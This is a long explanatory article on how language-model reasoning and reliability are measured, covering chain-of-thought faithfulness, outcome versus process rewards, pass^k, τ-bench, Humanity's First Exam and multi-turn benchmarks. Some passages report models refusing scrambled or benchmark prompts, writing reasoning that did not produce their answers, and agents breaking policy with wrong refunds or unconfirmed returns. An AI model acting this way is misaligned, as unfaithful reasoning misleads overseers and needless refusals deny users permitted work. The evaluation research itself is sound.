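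*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers an even simpler explanation for the drops caused by adding irrelevant details, which is that many of the details may not be irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released that part of their data, so the new study had Claude Opus 4.6 write similar details for 945 problems. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops like the original ones. But many of the new details could reasonably change the answer, such as one stating that a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 details as truly irrelevant, and on those problems the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

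The filter may have removed some fair but tricky details along with the ambiguous ones. A second model kept three times as many details, and the two models often classified borderline cases differently. But the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection, so the rerun is good evidence that these newer models don't blindly turn every number in a grade-school problem into an operation. The implications for the weaker models of 2024 are less clear, because GPT-4o was the only one included in the rerun.

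Scrambling a problem's text without changing its numbers is a tougher test. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the AIME mathematics competition and altered the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the problem in a zigzag. Each prompt included instructions for undoing the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 largely kept their accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts. Open models' accuracy fell by up to 54% on average.

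Part of the open models' drop in accuracy probably comes from having to decode the problems. Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it reached the token limit, and unscrambling a long problem character by character itself takes many steps. They also gave models several unaltered problems in a row, and the open models became less accurate on the later ones. Long working can therefore reduce accuracy even when the problem is entirely familiar.

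### Asking the question backwards

Guessing on yes-or-no questions is much easier to detect if researchers also ask the reversed question. A model that always answers "no" gets half of the questions right but never both in a pair, and a model that answers at random gets both right a quarter of the time.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 leading models and one comparison model on 4,834 such pairs. The ordinary prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and contained no misleading hints. One question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, for instance by arguing that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. When the researchers asked whether the salt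 flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

The first argument is valid, and a step-level grader would pass it. But if it had determined the answer, the model would have answered yes to the reversed question. Researchers call written reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is different from soundness, because a model can write a valid argument that played no part in its answer, or accurately write out the bad argument it relied on.

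Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
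| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Models trained to reason at length generally had much lower rates of unfaithful pairs, but accuracy did not reliably predict the rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking but had a quarter of its rate. A different word order may also lead a model to recall different facts, which could explain the results without unfaithful reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the model before it began to reason. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

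They also found that, on hard mathematics problems, models sometimes reached the right answer through a clearly illogical step without flagging it, then classified the same step as illogical when asked about it separately. The ProofGrid paper reports a similar inconsistency in formal proofs.

### Cutting off and disturbing the working

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes out its reasoning, removing the reasoning should not change the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting off the written reasoning after each sentence and asking for the answer immediately. If the answer no longer changes after the second of ten sentences, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the other eight.

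However, an unchanged answer does not prove that the written reasoning misrepresents the model's process. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without written reasoning mostly when they had a strong initial belief. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely when their initial belief was weak. Similarly, a person who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write a correct explanation of why.

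Altering a step is more informative than deleting it, because a model that depends on its working has to respond to the change. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version learned to write only the operations: subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13, divide by 2. Another also wrote the new equation, which the researchers call a state, after each operation: −4(2x + 13) = −132, then 2x + 13 = 33, and so on to x = 10.

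In some tests, researchers replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides of the equation. This doesn't change the value of x, but a model that is really following the steps must undo the addition or account for it.

| | States after every step | No states |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without disturbance | 97.3% | 58.7% |
| Right answers with wrong steps, without disturbance | 0% | 16.6% |
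| Right answers with wrong steps, with disturbance | At most 3% | Up to 35% |
| Right answers when each step had a 30% chance of disturbance | 190 | 428 |

A version that gave the answer with no working reached 56.4%, so listing the operations barely raised the score. The model could write "divide by −4" and then produce an answer that didn't depend on the division. These results put g, the chance of a right answer from unsound working, at about 0.19 without states and 0 with them. Grading only the final answers would therefore have measured soundness correctly for the version that wrote its states, but overstated it for the version that listed only operations.

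Because of the same dependence, the state-writing model tended to carry an error forward once it wrote a wrong equation. The model without states often reached the right answer despite a disturbed step, which is useful to anyone who needs only the answer. Nadgir and colleagues recommend writing states at a moderate frequency to balance accuracy and robustness.

The equation result comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on one type of equation, so it may not apply to leading systems. But writing states also helped on a second task, tracking what characters in a story believe. Accuracy was 86.6% with written states and 43.8% with working of similar length that only described each change, so the benefit didn't come just from writing more.

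### Code instead of an argument

Tools can also let a model reach a right answer without fully justifying it. For example, if a problem asks for the smallest value of an expression, a model that can run code may search numerically and report the lowest value it finds, without showing that no lower value exists. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models, with and without a code tool, on 1,000 competition problems selected so that code is helpful but not sufficient. They assessed the reasoning only where the final answer was right.

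| Average of seven models | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution that are missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Direct comparisons won, with GPT-5 as judge | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Score from a model trained to check steps | 76.7 | 71.1 |

Answers improved while all three measures of reasoning got worse. Arithmetic errors became rarer, but errors of logic and unjustified assumptions became more common. The researchers read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54% of them.

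Some models differed from the average. The largest gain in accuracy was o4-mini's, from 45.1% to 64.4%, and the judge slightly preferred its solutions with code. The judge also preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with code, although their step score fell from 77.9 to 57.8. These contradictory verdicts call for caution, since models did the grading and a step-checking model may be unreliable on long solutions. A solution may also lack a reference step only because the model used a different valid method.

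Reasoning quality generally fell further as the number of tool calls rose. This trend is weaker evidence than the comparison with and without tools, because a model may call the tool more often on problems where it would struggle to justify its answer anyway. Still, the results make it plausible that a tool can widen the gap between answers and steps by making the answer easier to find without making the argument easier to write.

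### Supplying one correct value

Researchers can also give a model all the earlier steps of a solution, with their answers, and ask it to do only the next one. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 449 university problems in science, engineering and mathematics and divided the instructors' solutions into small questions with checkable answers. They then tested Gemini 3 Flash this way on the problems it had failed. Its accuracy on the next step was usually about 80% to 90%.

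This is less surprising under the compounding model. The failed text problems had about 11 steps on average, and if each step has an independent 85% chance of being correct, the chance that all 11 are correct is only 17% (0.85^11). A step-level grader might find most steps correct in a solution that scores zero.

Gao and colleagues gave the model different kinds of help to find out whether it lacked a plan or correct values. Telling it which intermediate question to ask improved its final answers only a little. Also giving it the answer to that question helped much more, nearly as much as listing all the intermediate questions up to that point without answers. The advantage of having the answers was greatest around the middle of a solution, where several earlier results have to be combined.

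The model could therefore often finish a problem once it had a correct value to build on. Its main difficulty on these problems was producing the values reliably and carrying them forward. Similarly, in the payroll job, an agent that receives the correct product for Ana's pay can use it properly even if it would have calculated that product wrongly itself.

### Right answers that don't reach the output

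A final-answer score can also be too low. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave small Qwen3.5 models logic questions with three possible answers: true, false and unknown. The models had to choose immediately, without written reasoning, and the answer a model scored highest counted as its choice. On one set of questions, the 9-billion-parameter model chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000 and scored 33%, no better than chance.

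The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the right answer. It was correct on 83% of the same questions. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so they also tried a much weaker correction that works only on the model's own scores. For one question whose right answer was "true", the scores were:

| Answer | Original score | Fixed correction | Corrected score |
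|---|---|---|---|
| True | −5.89 | +3.25 | −2.64 |
| False | −6.18 | +1.55 | −4.63 |
| Unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |

The correction is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answer to any particular one. Yan and colleagues chose the correction that made the three answers about equally common on a separate set of questions, without using the answer key. It raised accuracy from 33% to 60% on this set and from 33% to 68% on ProofWriter, a test of logic in ordinary language. The model's scores therefore contained useful evidence about individual questions, but a strong preference for "unknown" had hidden it.

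The method assumes that the three answers are equally common, which was true of these tests but often isn't true of others. It did not reliably help the older Pythia models. It applies to forced choices, and a model that can write out its reasoning may not have the problem. But if a model gives nearly the same answer to every question, a score at chance level is poor evidence that it can't reason.

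### Rewarding answers or steps

Training may also affect how well a model's final answers reflect its reasoning. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on the steps. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two on GSM8K. One model learned from final answers through reinforcement learning, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people, a form of process supervision. People then checked the steps behind the right answers.

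| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two models' answer scores differ by about one point, but only about 61% of all the first model's solutions were sound, compared with 69% of the second's. Answer feedback was less harmful when Uesato and colleagues used it to train a separate model to predict from the working whether the final answer would be right. This model's judgments resembled those of a model trained on step labels. In their best system, which had first learned from human-written solutions, rewards based on these judgments reduced the share of right-answer solutions containing wrong steps to 3.4%.

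Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* and collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They trained a model on these labels to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. It chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a similar model trained on final answers. The step labels helped to find right answers, but the experiment didn't measure how many of the chosen solutions used sound reasoning.

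Today's reasoning models learn largely from automatically checked answers, so it matters whether such training improves the steps too. The formula for accuracy gives a reason to think it can. A sound solution always earns the reward, while an unsound one earns it with probability g. If s is the share of sound solutions, a sound solution beats the average reward by:

(1 − s)(1 − g)

With s = 0.5 and g = 0.25, the advantage is 0.375, so training strongly favours sound reasoning. Raising g to 0.9 reduces the advantage to 0.05. If a shortcut always reaches the right answer, training on answers does not discourage it. Answer rewards should therefore work best on problems that are hard to get right by luck.

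Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewarding correct answers also improves reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on answers, and counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and a model judge accepted the reasoning. The trained model did better on AIME problems, which suggests that its reasoning had improved too. However, the judge was a small model. AIME answers are also hard to guess, so the result may not carry over to multiple-choice questions or to problems where spotting a pattern is enough.

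GPT-5's smaller gap on the inequality problems is consistent with this finding but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what it rewarded in training.

There is also evidence that training can improve reasoning directly while the answer stays fixed. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of solutions with the same intermediate and final results, one that used code to support an argument and one that used code in place of it, and trained the model to prefer the first. With the code tool, its accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%, and the judge preferred its new solutions to the old ones 58.2% of the time. Prompting the original model to treat code results as hints produced solutions that won 52.7% of comparisons, but lowered accuracy to 25.1%. The trained model also left out fewer reference steps, but its step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3, so its arguments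 were fuller without the individual steps being clearly more correct.

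## Repeated attempts at the same task

A user usually sees a model attempt a task once, and another attempt might turn out differently. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, tiny numerical differences between runs can change a reply. Running every task several times shows how much a model's results vary, without anyone having to read the steps it took.

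### Counting successes over several attempts

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and the model succeeds c times. The obvious estimate of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is (c/n)^k, but for k above 1 this is too high on average. The standard estimators instead consider every group of k attempts that the tester could have drawn from the n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

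Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For example, if a model succeeds in four of five attempts at one task, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes and none contains two failures, so pass^2 for that task is 0.6 and pass@2 is 1.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different scores on the other measures:

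| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% on every task | 100% on eight tasks in ten, 0% on the other two |
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

Model B is usually easier to deploy. The operator can use a few test runs to find the tasks it can't do, give those to a person, and rely on the model for the rest. Model A can fail on any task, so someone has to check all of its work. Model B loses this advantage if new tasks don't resemble the tested ones, because nobody can predict which ones it will fail. Model A is better if right answers are easy to recognise, since eight attempts will almost always include one.

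Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) contains a milder real example. The company gave models 161 questions about scientific images, with tools for running code and inspecting the images, and ran each question three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once. But Astra solved 63% in all three runs and Kimi only 45%, so the outcome varied between runs on roughly 12% of questions for Astra and 30% for Kimi.

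### τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and uses tools to look up and change orders or flight bookings under a written company policy. A program then checks that the final database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The customer wants the same thing in every run but may word it differently, so repeated runs test whether the agent handles the same request reliably.

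GPT-4o did best of the twelve models, passing 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, the chance of passing a task on all eight attempts, was below 25%. This figure would have been 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of passing every task, and 61% if it always passed or always failed each task. GPT-4o therefore passed some tasks consistently and many others only some of the time. Even a perfect pass^8 would not have guaranteed good service, because an agent could pass after returning an item without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy required.

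Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, says it released two extended versions, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. One addition was telecom support tasks, in which the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking. In the banking tasks, agents must find the relevant information in a collection of documents before they act.

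In May 2026, Sierra put the banking test's remaining headroom on a single attempt at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37%. Artificial Analysis has since moved the banking test and the telecom test from τ²-bench to its list of legacy evaluations. Their place on that list doesn't show that agents have mastered customer service, even though the list also includes nearly saturated tests such as GPQA Diamond.

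High scores on the older tasks are also hard to interpret. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that some tasks remain unsolvable or have more than one possible correct outcome, and that τ-bench's method of combining scores overestimates some models. Unsolvable tasks lower the highest score an agent can legitimately reach, and tasks with several correct outcomes can make an agent look inconsistent even when it was right every time.

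### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which measures consistency on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

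Google DeepMind wrote new seed questions for Humanity's First Exam and tried them on five models in May and June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model had four attempts at a question, and the team kept the question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly.

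The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in all. Faisal reports that the team sampled each prompt six times, with no web search or code. If a model answers a prompt correctly on five of the six attempts, the pass^k estimator with k = 4 gives that prompt C(5,4)/C(6,4) = 5/15, so one wrong answer removes two thirds of the credit.

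Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their family pass@4 was 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, at 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%, and the weakest model had 18.6%.

The score drops partly because a model must give 16 right answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, its family score would have been about 70% (0.978^16). Its actual family score was 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a small number of families, which makes it more like Model B than Model A. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so their score is not comparable with the 85.8%.

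### Errors in reading images

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of all wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Visual errors were so common partly because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image, but the error rate was still about twice as high on prompts with images as on those without.

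Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the misreading. In one example from Artificial Analysis, models had to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot in a laboratory image. Grok 4.7 viewed the image or processed versions of it 20 times over 27 turns and still gave the wrong range, apparently because it measured the printed label instead of the spot. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and gave the right answer in six turns.

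### The effect of selecting past failures

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. A tester looking for faults picks the questions most likely to expose them, while assessing reliability requires a sample that matches what users will ask, even though that sample may uncover fewer new faults.

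Humanity's First Exam was built to find faults, so its scores are a poor guide to how often a model fails on everyday questions. If 5% of the easy questions people ask were like those in the exam, and a model were perfectly consistent on the rest, a family score of 85.8% on the exam would correspond to 99.3% over all easy questions. The 5% is invented, and the real share depends on the user. It would be much higher for someone who counts stock from photographs.

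The filter also admits questions that models only occasionally get wrong. With five models and four attempts each, a question has 20 chances to produce an error. If every model answered it correctly 97% of the time, it would still have a 46% chance of getting in (1 − 0.97^20). The exam therefore probably mixes questions that models consistently get wrong with questions that one model happened to miss.

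Selection may also affect the ranking. Of the five models on the panel, two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the questions would tend to be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models. The published scores don't show whether this happened. Future versions will probably have a similar bias, because Google is running a competition until 15 December to collect more everyday questions that models get wrong.

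The model also answers each exam question in a single turn. Kelly and colleagues chose this format so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness. An agent might zoom in on the mugs and correct its count, or act on the wrong count and carry the error through the later steps of a long task. The exam can't show which is more common.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

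The most detailed evidence on agents comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

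They divided reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What they measured | Change in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remained after tool faults, format changes or rewording | Modest gains on rewording; most models already coped well with the rest |
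| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its results | Better calibration, but mixed results on telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how badly | Fewer violations |

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures. If it succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its stated confidence which results to check. Agents generally improved at telling successes from failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

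Over 24 months, an overall score combining the first three dimensions rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but severe failure. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

The conclusion depends partly on how they measured consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Model A's 80% success rate gives 0.36, while Model B always gets 1, even on the tasks it can't do. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0. This may explain part of the flat trend, and why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason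 for the second finding, which is that larger models can solve a task in more ways.

The test settings may also have disadvantaged newer models. The researchers turned off random word choice where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran on their defaults. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. It is good evidence that, up to mid-2026, higher accuracy did not automatically bring equal gains in consistency, but the size of the gap is less certain.

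### When retrying and checking work

Users can get reliable results from an agent with a low pass^k if software checks each attempt and reruns the task when the check fails. If the check is perfect and the agent has some chance of success, repeated attempts will eventually produce a right answer, so pass@k becomes the relevant measure. Yao and colleagues note that pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where unit tests can verify the result.

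Most checks are imperfect. Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b. If the system retries until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is:

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

The table applies this formula to two agents, using the error rates that Kong and colleagues measured for model judges on mathematical proofs. A success rate of 40% is realistic for a weak planner. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks.

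| Checker | Final answers right if p = 80% | Final answers right if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's error rates | 86% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5's error rates | 92% | 66% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% |

With either of the imperfect checkers, between 34% and 49% of the weaker agent's accepted answers are still wrong. On tasks that an agent can't do at all, retrying is harmful because it makes the operator more likely to receive an approved wrong answer instead of a clear failure. If Model B attempts such a task eight times, a checker that accepts 27% of wrong answers will accept at least one of them 92% of the time (1 − 0.73^8). These calculations assume that the checker errs independently each time. A checker that keeps missing the same flaw would do worse on some tasks and better on others.

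Voting needs no checker, but it works only when the right answer is the most common one. If Model A answers each question five times, the majority is right about 94% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Model B stays at 80% however many times it answers. Since GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam were concentrated in a few families, voting would probably help it less than its 97.8% accuracy suggests. A perfect checker could in principle pick out the right answer to many of the questions it answers inconsistently, but checking how many mugs have no steam requires the same perception as counting them.

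On the scientific-image test, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% at $0.06 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% at about thirty times the price. Someone who can reliably recognise right answers could therefore buy about thirty attempts from Sol for the price of one from Opus.

Failed attempts also have to be harmless. A programming agent can work on a copy of the code and throw away anything that fails the tests. Yao and colleagues point out that a customer-service agent gets only one chance with the customer. In the payroll example, running the job again wouldn't bring back the extra $20 already sent to Ana. If the bank's system allows it, the payroll agent could instead prepare the transfers and have them checked before sending them.

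Rabanser and colleagues say human review has helped coding assistants spread widely despite their imperfect reliability, because a programmer can reject a bad change before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably could still be useful to someone who reviews its work, but should not work unsupervised.

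## Tests with a user in the exchange, simulated or real

People often begin with an incomplete request and add details as they go. To measure how much this affects performance, researchers can give a model the same task twice, once with all the details at the start and once with the details spread over several turns. Because the task is the same, a lower score on the second version can't be due to a harder problem.

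### The same instructions, at once or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. One grade-school problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn. A model that learns Jay's rate and target before it learns about the melting may answer three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

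Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It chose the shard that best fit the conversation and rephrased it without changing its content. The experiment had five conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | Ordinary benchmark performance |
| Concat | All the shards in one message, as a list | Whether splitting and rewording lost information |
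| Sharded | At most one new shard per turn | The effect of gradual disclosure |
| Recap | The sharded conversation, then a message repeating every shard | Whether a final reminder helps |
| Snowball | One new shard per turn, plus all the earlier ones | Whether constant reminders help |

A model that does well in the first two conditions but badly in the third has trouble with the conversation, not the wording. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and mathematics. Average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% in sharded conversations. Every model did worse, even in conversations of only two turns. The paper's better-known figure, an average drop of 39%, is a relative loss, and it is larger than the 28% that the two averages imply, probably because it averages the losses on each task.

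The scoring was more lenient in the sharded condition. The conversation ended in success as soon as any attempt was right, so a model could answer wrongly on several turns and still pass, whereas it had only one attempt with the full instruction.

Laban and Hayashi split the drop into a fall in aptitude, which is a model's performance in its best conversations, and a rise in unreliability, which is the gap between its best and worst conversations. According to the summary in *SeDT* (2026), aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. With changes of that size, a model that scores 90 in its best conversations and 65 in its worst when given the full instruction would drop to about 76 and 23. The model can often still do the task, but its result depends much more on how the conversation goes.

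One reason suggested by the transcripts is that models tended to propose a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep relying on that solution after new facts had contradicted it. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long additions, where a model's earlier mistakes made further ones more likely. Making word choice less random did not solve the problem, and according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations*, the only reliable remedy was to give the model all the information at the beginning.

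### Newer models and training

Laban's team later repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Improvement was greatest on Python programming, one of the most commercially important tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. The effect therefore persisted despite a large rise in ordinary benchmark scores.

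Two papers propose competing ways to remove the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users say and what models take them to mean. It argues that larger models alone won't close this gap, and it adds a second model that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) instead trained the models themselves. Before training, they lost at least 31% in sharded conversations. Training recovered 75% to 100% of that loss, although the smallest model got worse at single-turn tasks. On database queries, sharded scores rose from 25–40% to 51–82%.

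The training result suggests that a separate rewriting model is unnecessary and that much of the loss comes from habits that ordinary training doesn't remove. But both studies used split benchmark instructions, so neither shows how well its remedy works when users change their minds.

### Coding agents with a user who replies

In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, the user has a fixed set of facts to disclose. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave eleven coding agents 72 bug-fixing tasks and had a simulated user respond to their work. After each turn, the software ran the tests, and the user answered the agent's question or complained about the most serious remaining fault. The researchers set in advance what the user could reveal and how clearly the user would speak on each turn, so that every agent faced the same kind of user.

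The table shows the four leading agents. The first column of scores comes from 42 other tasks that gave the agents the whole problem at once.

| Agent | Separate single-turn tasks | Solved within 1 turn | Within 2 | Within 4 | Within 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6% | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
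| Grok 4.6 | 59.5% | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% |

Fable 5.1 led clearly on the single-turn tasks and on the first turn, but finished last of the four models. GPT-6 Astra went from last to first. The final order means little, because one task is worth 1.4 percentage points and Astra finished one task ahead of Opus 5 and Grok. Fable had solved 14 more tasks than Astra after one turn but 4 fewer after eight, which is a more substantial change. Part of Fable's deficit comes from refusals, which Wu and colleagues counted as failures.

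Fable's drop from 78.6% to 31.9% doesn't measure how much conversation lowers performance, since the tasks differ. A low first-turn score is almost built into UserSWE, because the user may open by saying only that an export "looks off", and 22 of the 72 tasks contain a second bug that the user raises later. The design does measure well how much agents gain from feedback, and all of them gained a lot.

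Feedback also helped in Yue, Zhu and colleagues' *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026). Six models had to recreate a web page from a deliberately incomplete description. In each of 20 rounds, they could submit a version and ask one yes-or-no question. All six scored higher than with a single round, with gains ranging from 0.1 points for Kimi K2 (48.9 to 49.0) to 3.9 points for Grok 4.1 Fast (53.2 to 57.1). On 46 puzzles whose stories made no sense without hidden facts, every model scored 0% when it couldn't ask questions, and the best solved 30% when it could. Conversation improves accuracy when it gives the model information it would otherwise lack, but reduces accuracy when it delays information the model could have had at the start.

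### Advice that changes what happens next

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as assistants that see through a person's smart glasses and give spoken advice. Another model plays the person by controlling a human figure in a simulated building. It follows the assistant's advice, and the assistant sees how the scene changes. A program checks whether the objects ended up in the required places and states. The simulated person completed every task with perfect advice and none without advice, so the score depends on the assistant.

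The researchers also made a static version of the same 120 tasks. They froze each episode just before the assistant had to act, showed the model the images up to that point and asked one question. A model judge compared the reply with a reference answer. The table shows averages for the eight models that took both versions, calculated from their published scores.

| Type of task | Static question | Live task |
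|---|---|---|
| Guiding someone step by step | 44% | 13% |
| Planning under time or resource limits | 48% | 19% |
| Helping a blind user | 53% | 31% |
| Making a decision | 65% | 61% |
| Preventing a mistake | 68% | 28% |
| Finding an object | 47% | 26% |
| All tasks | 54% | 30% |

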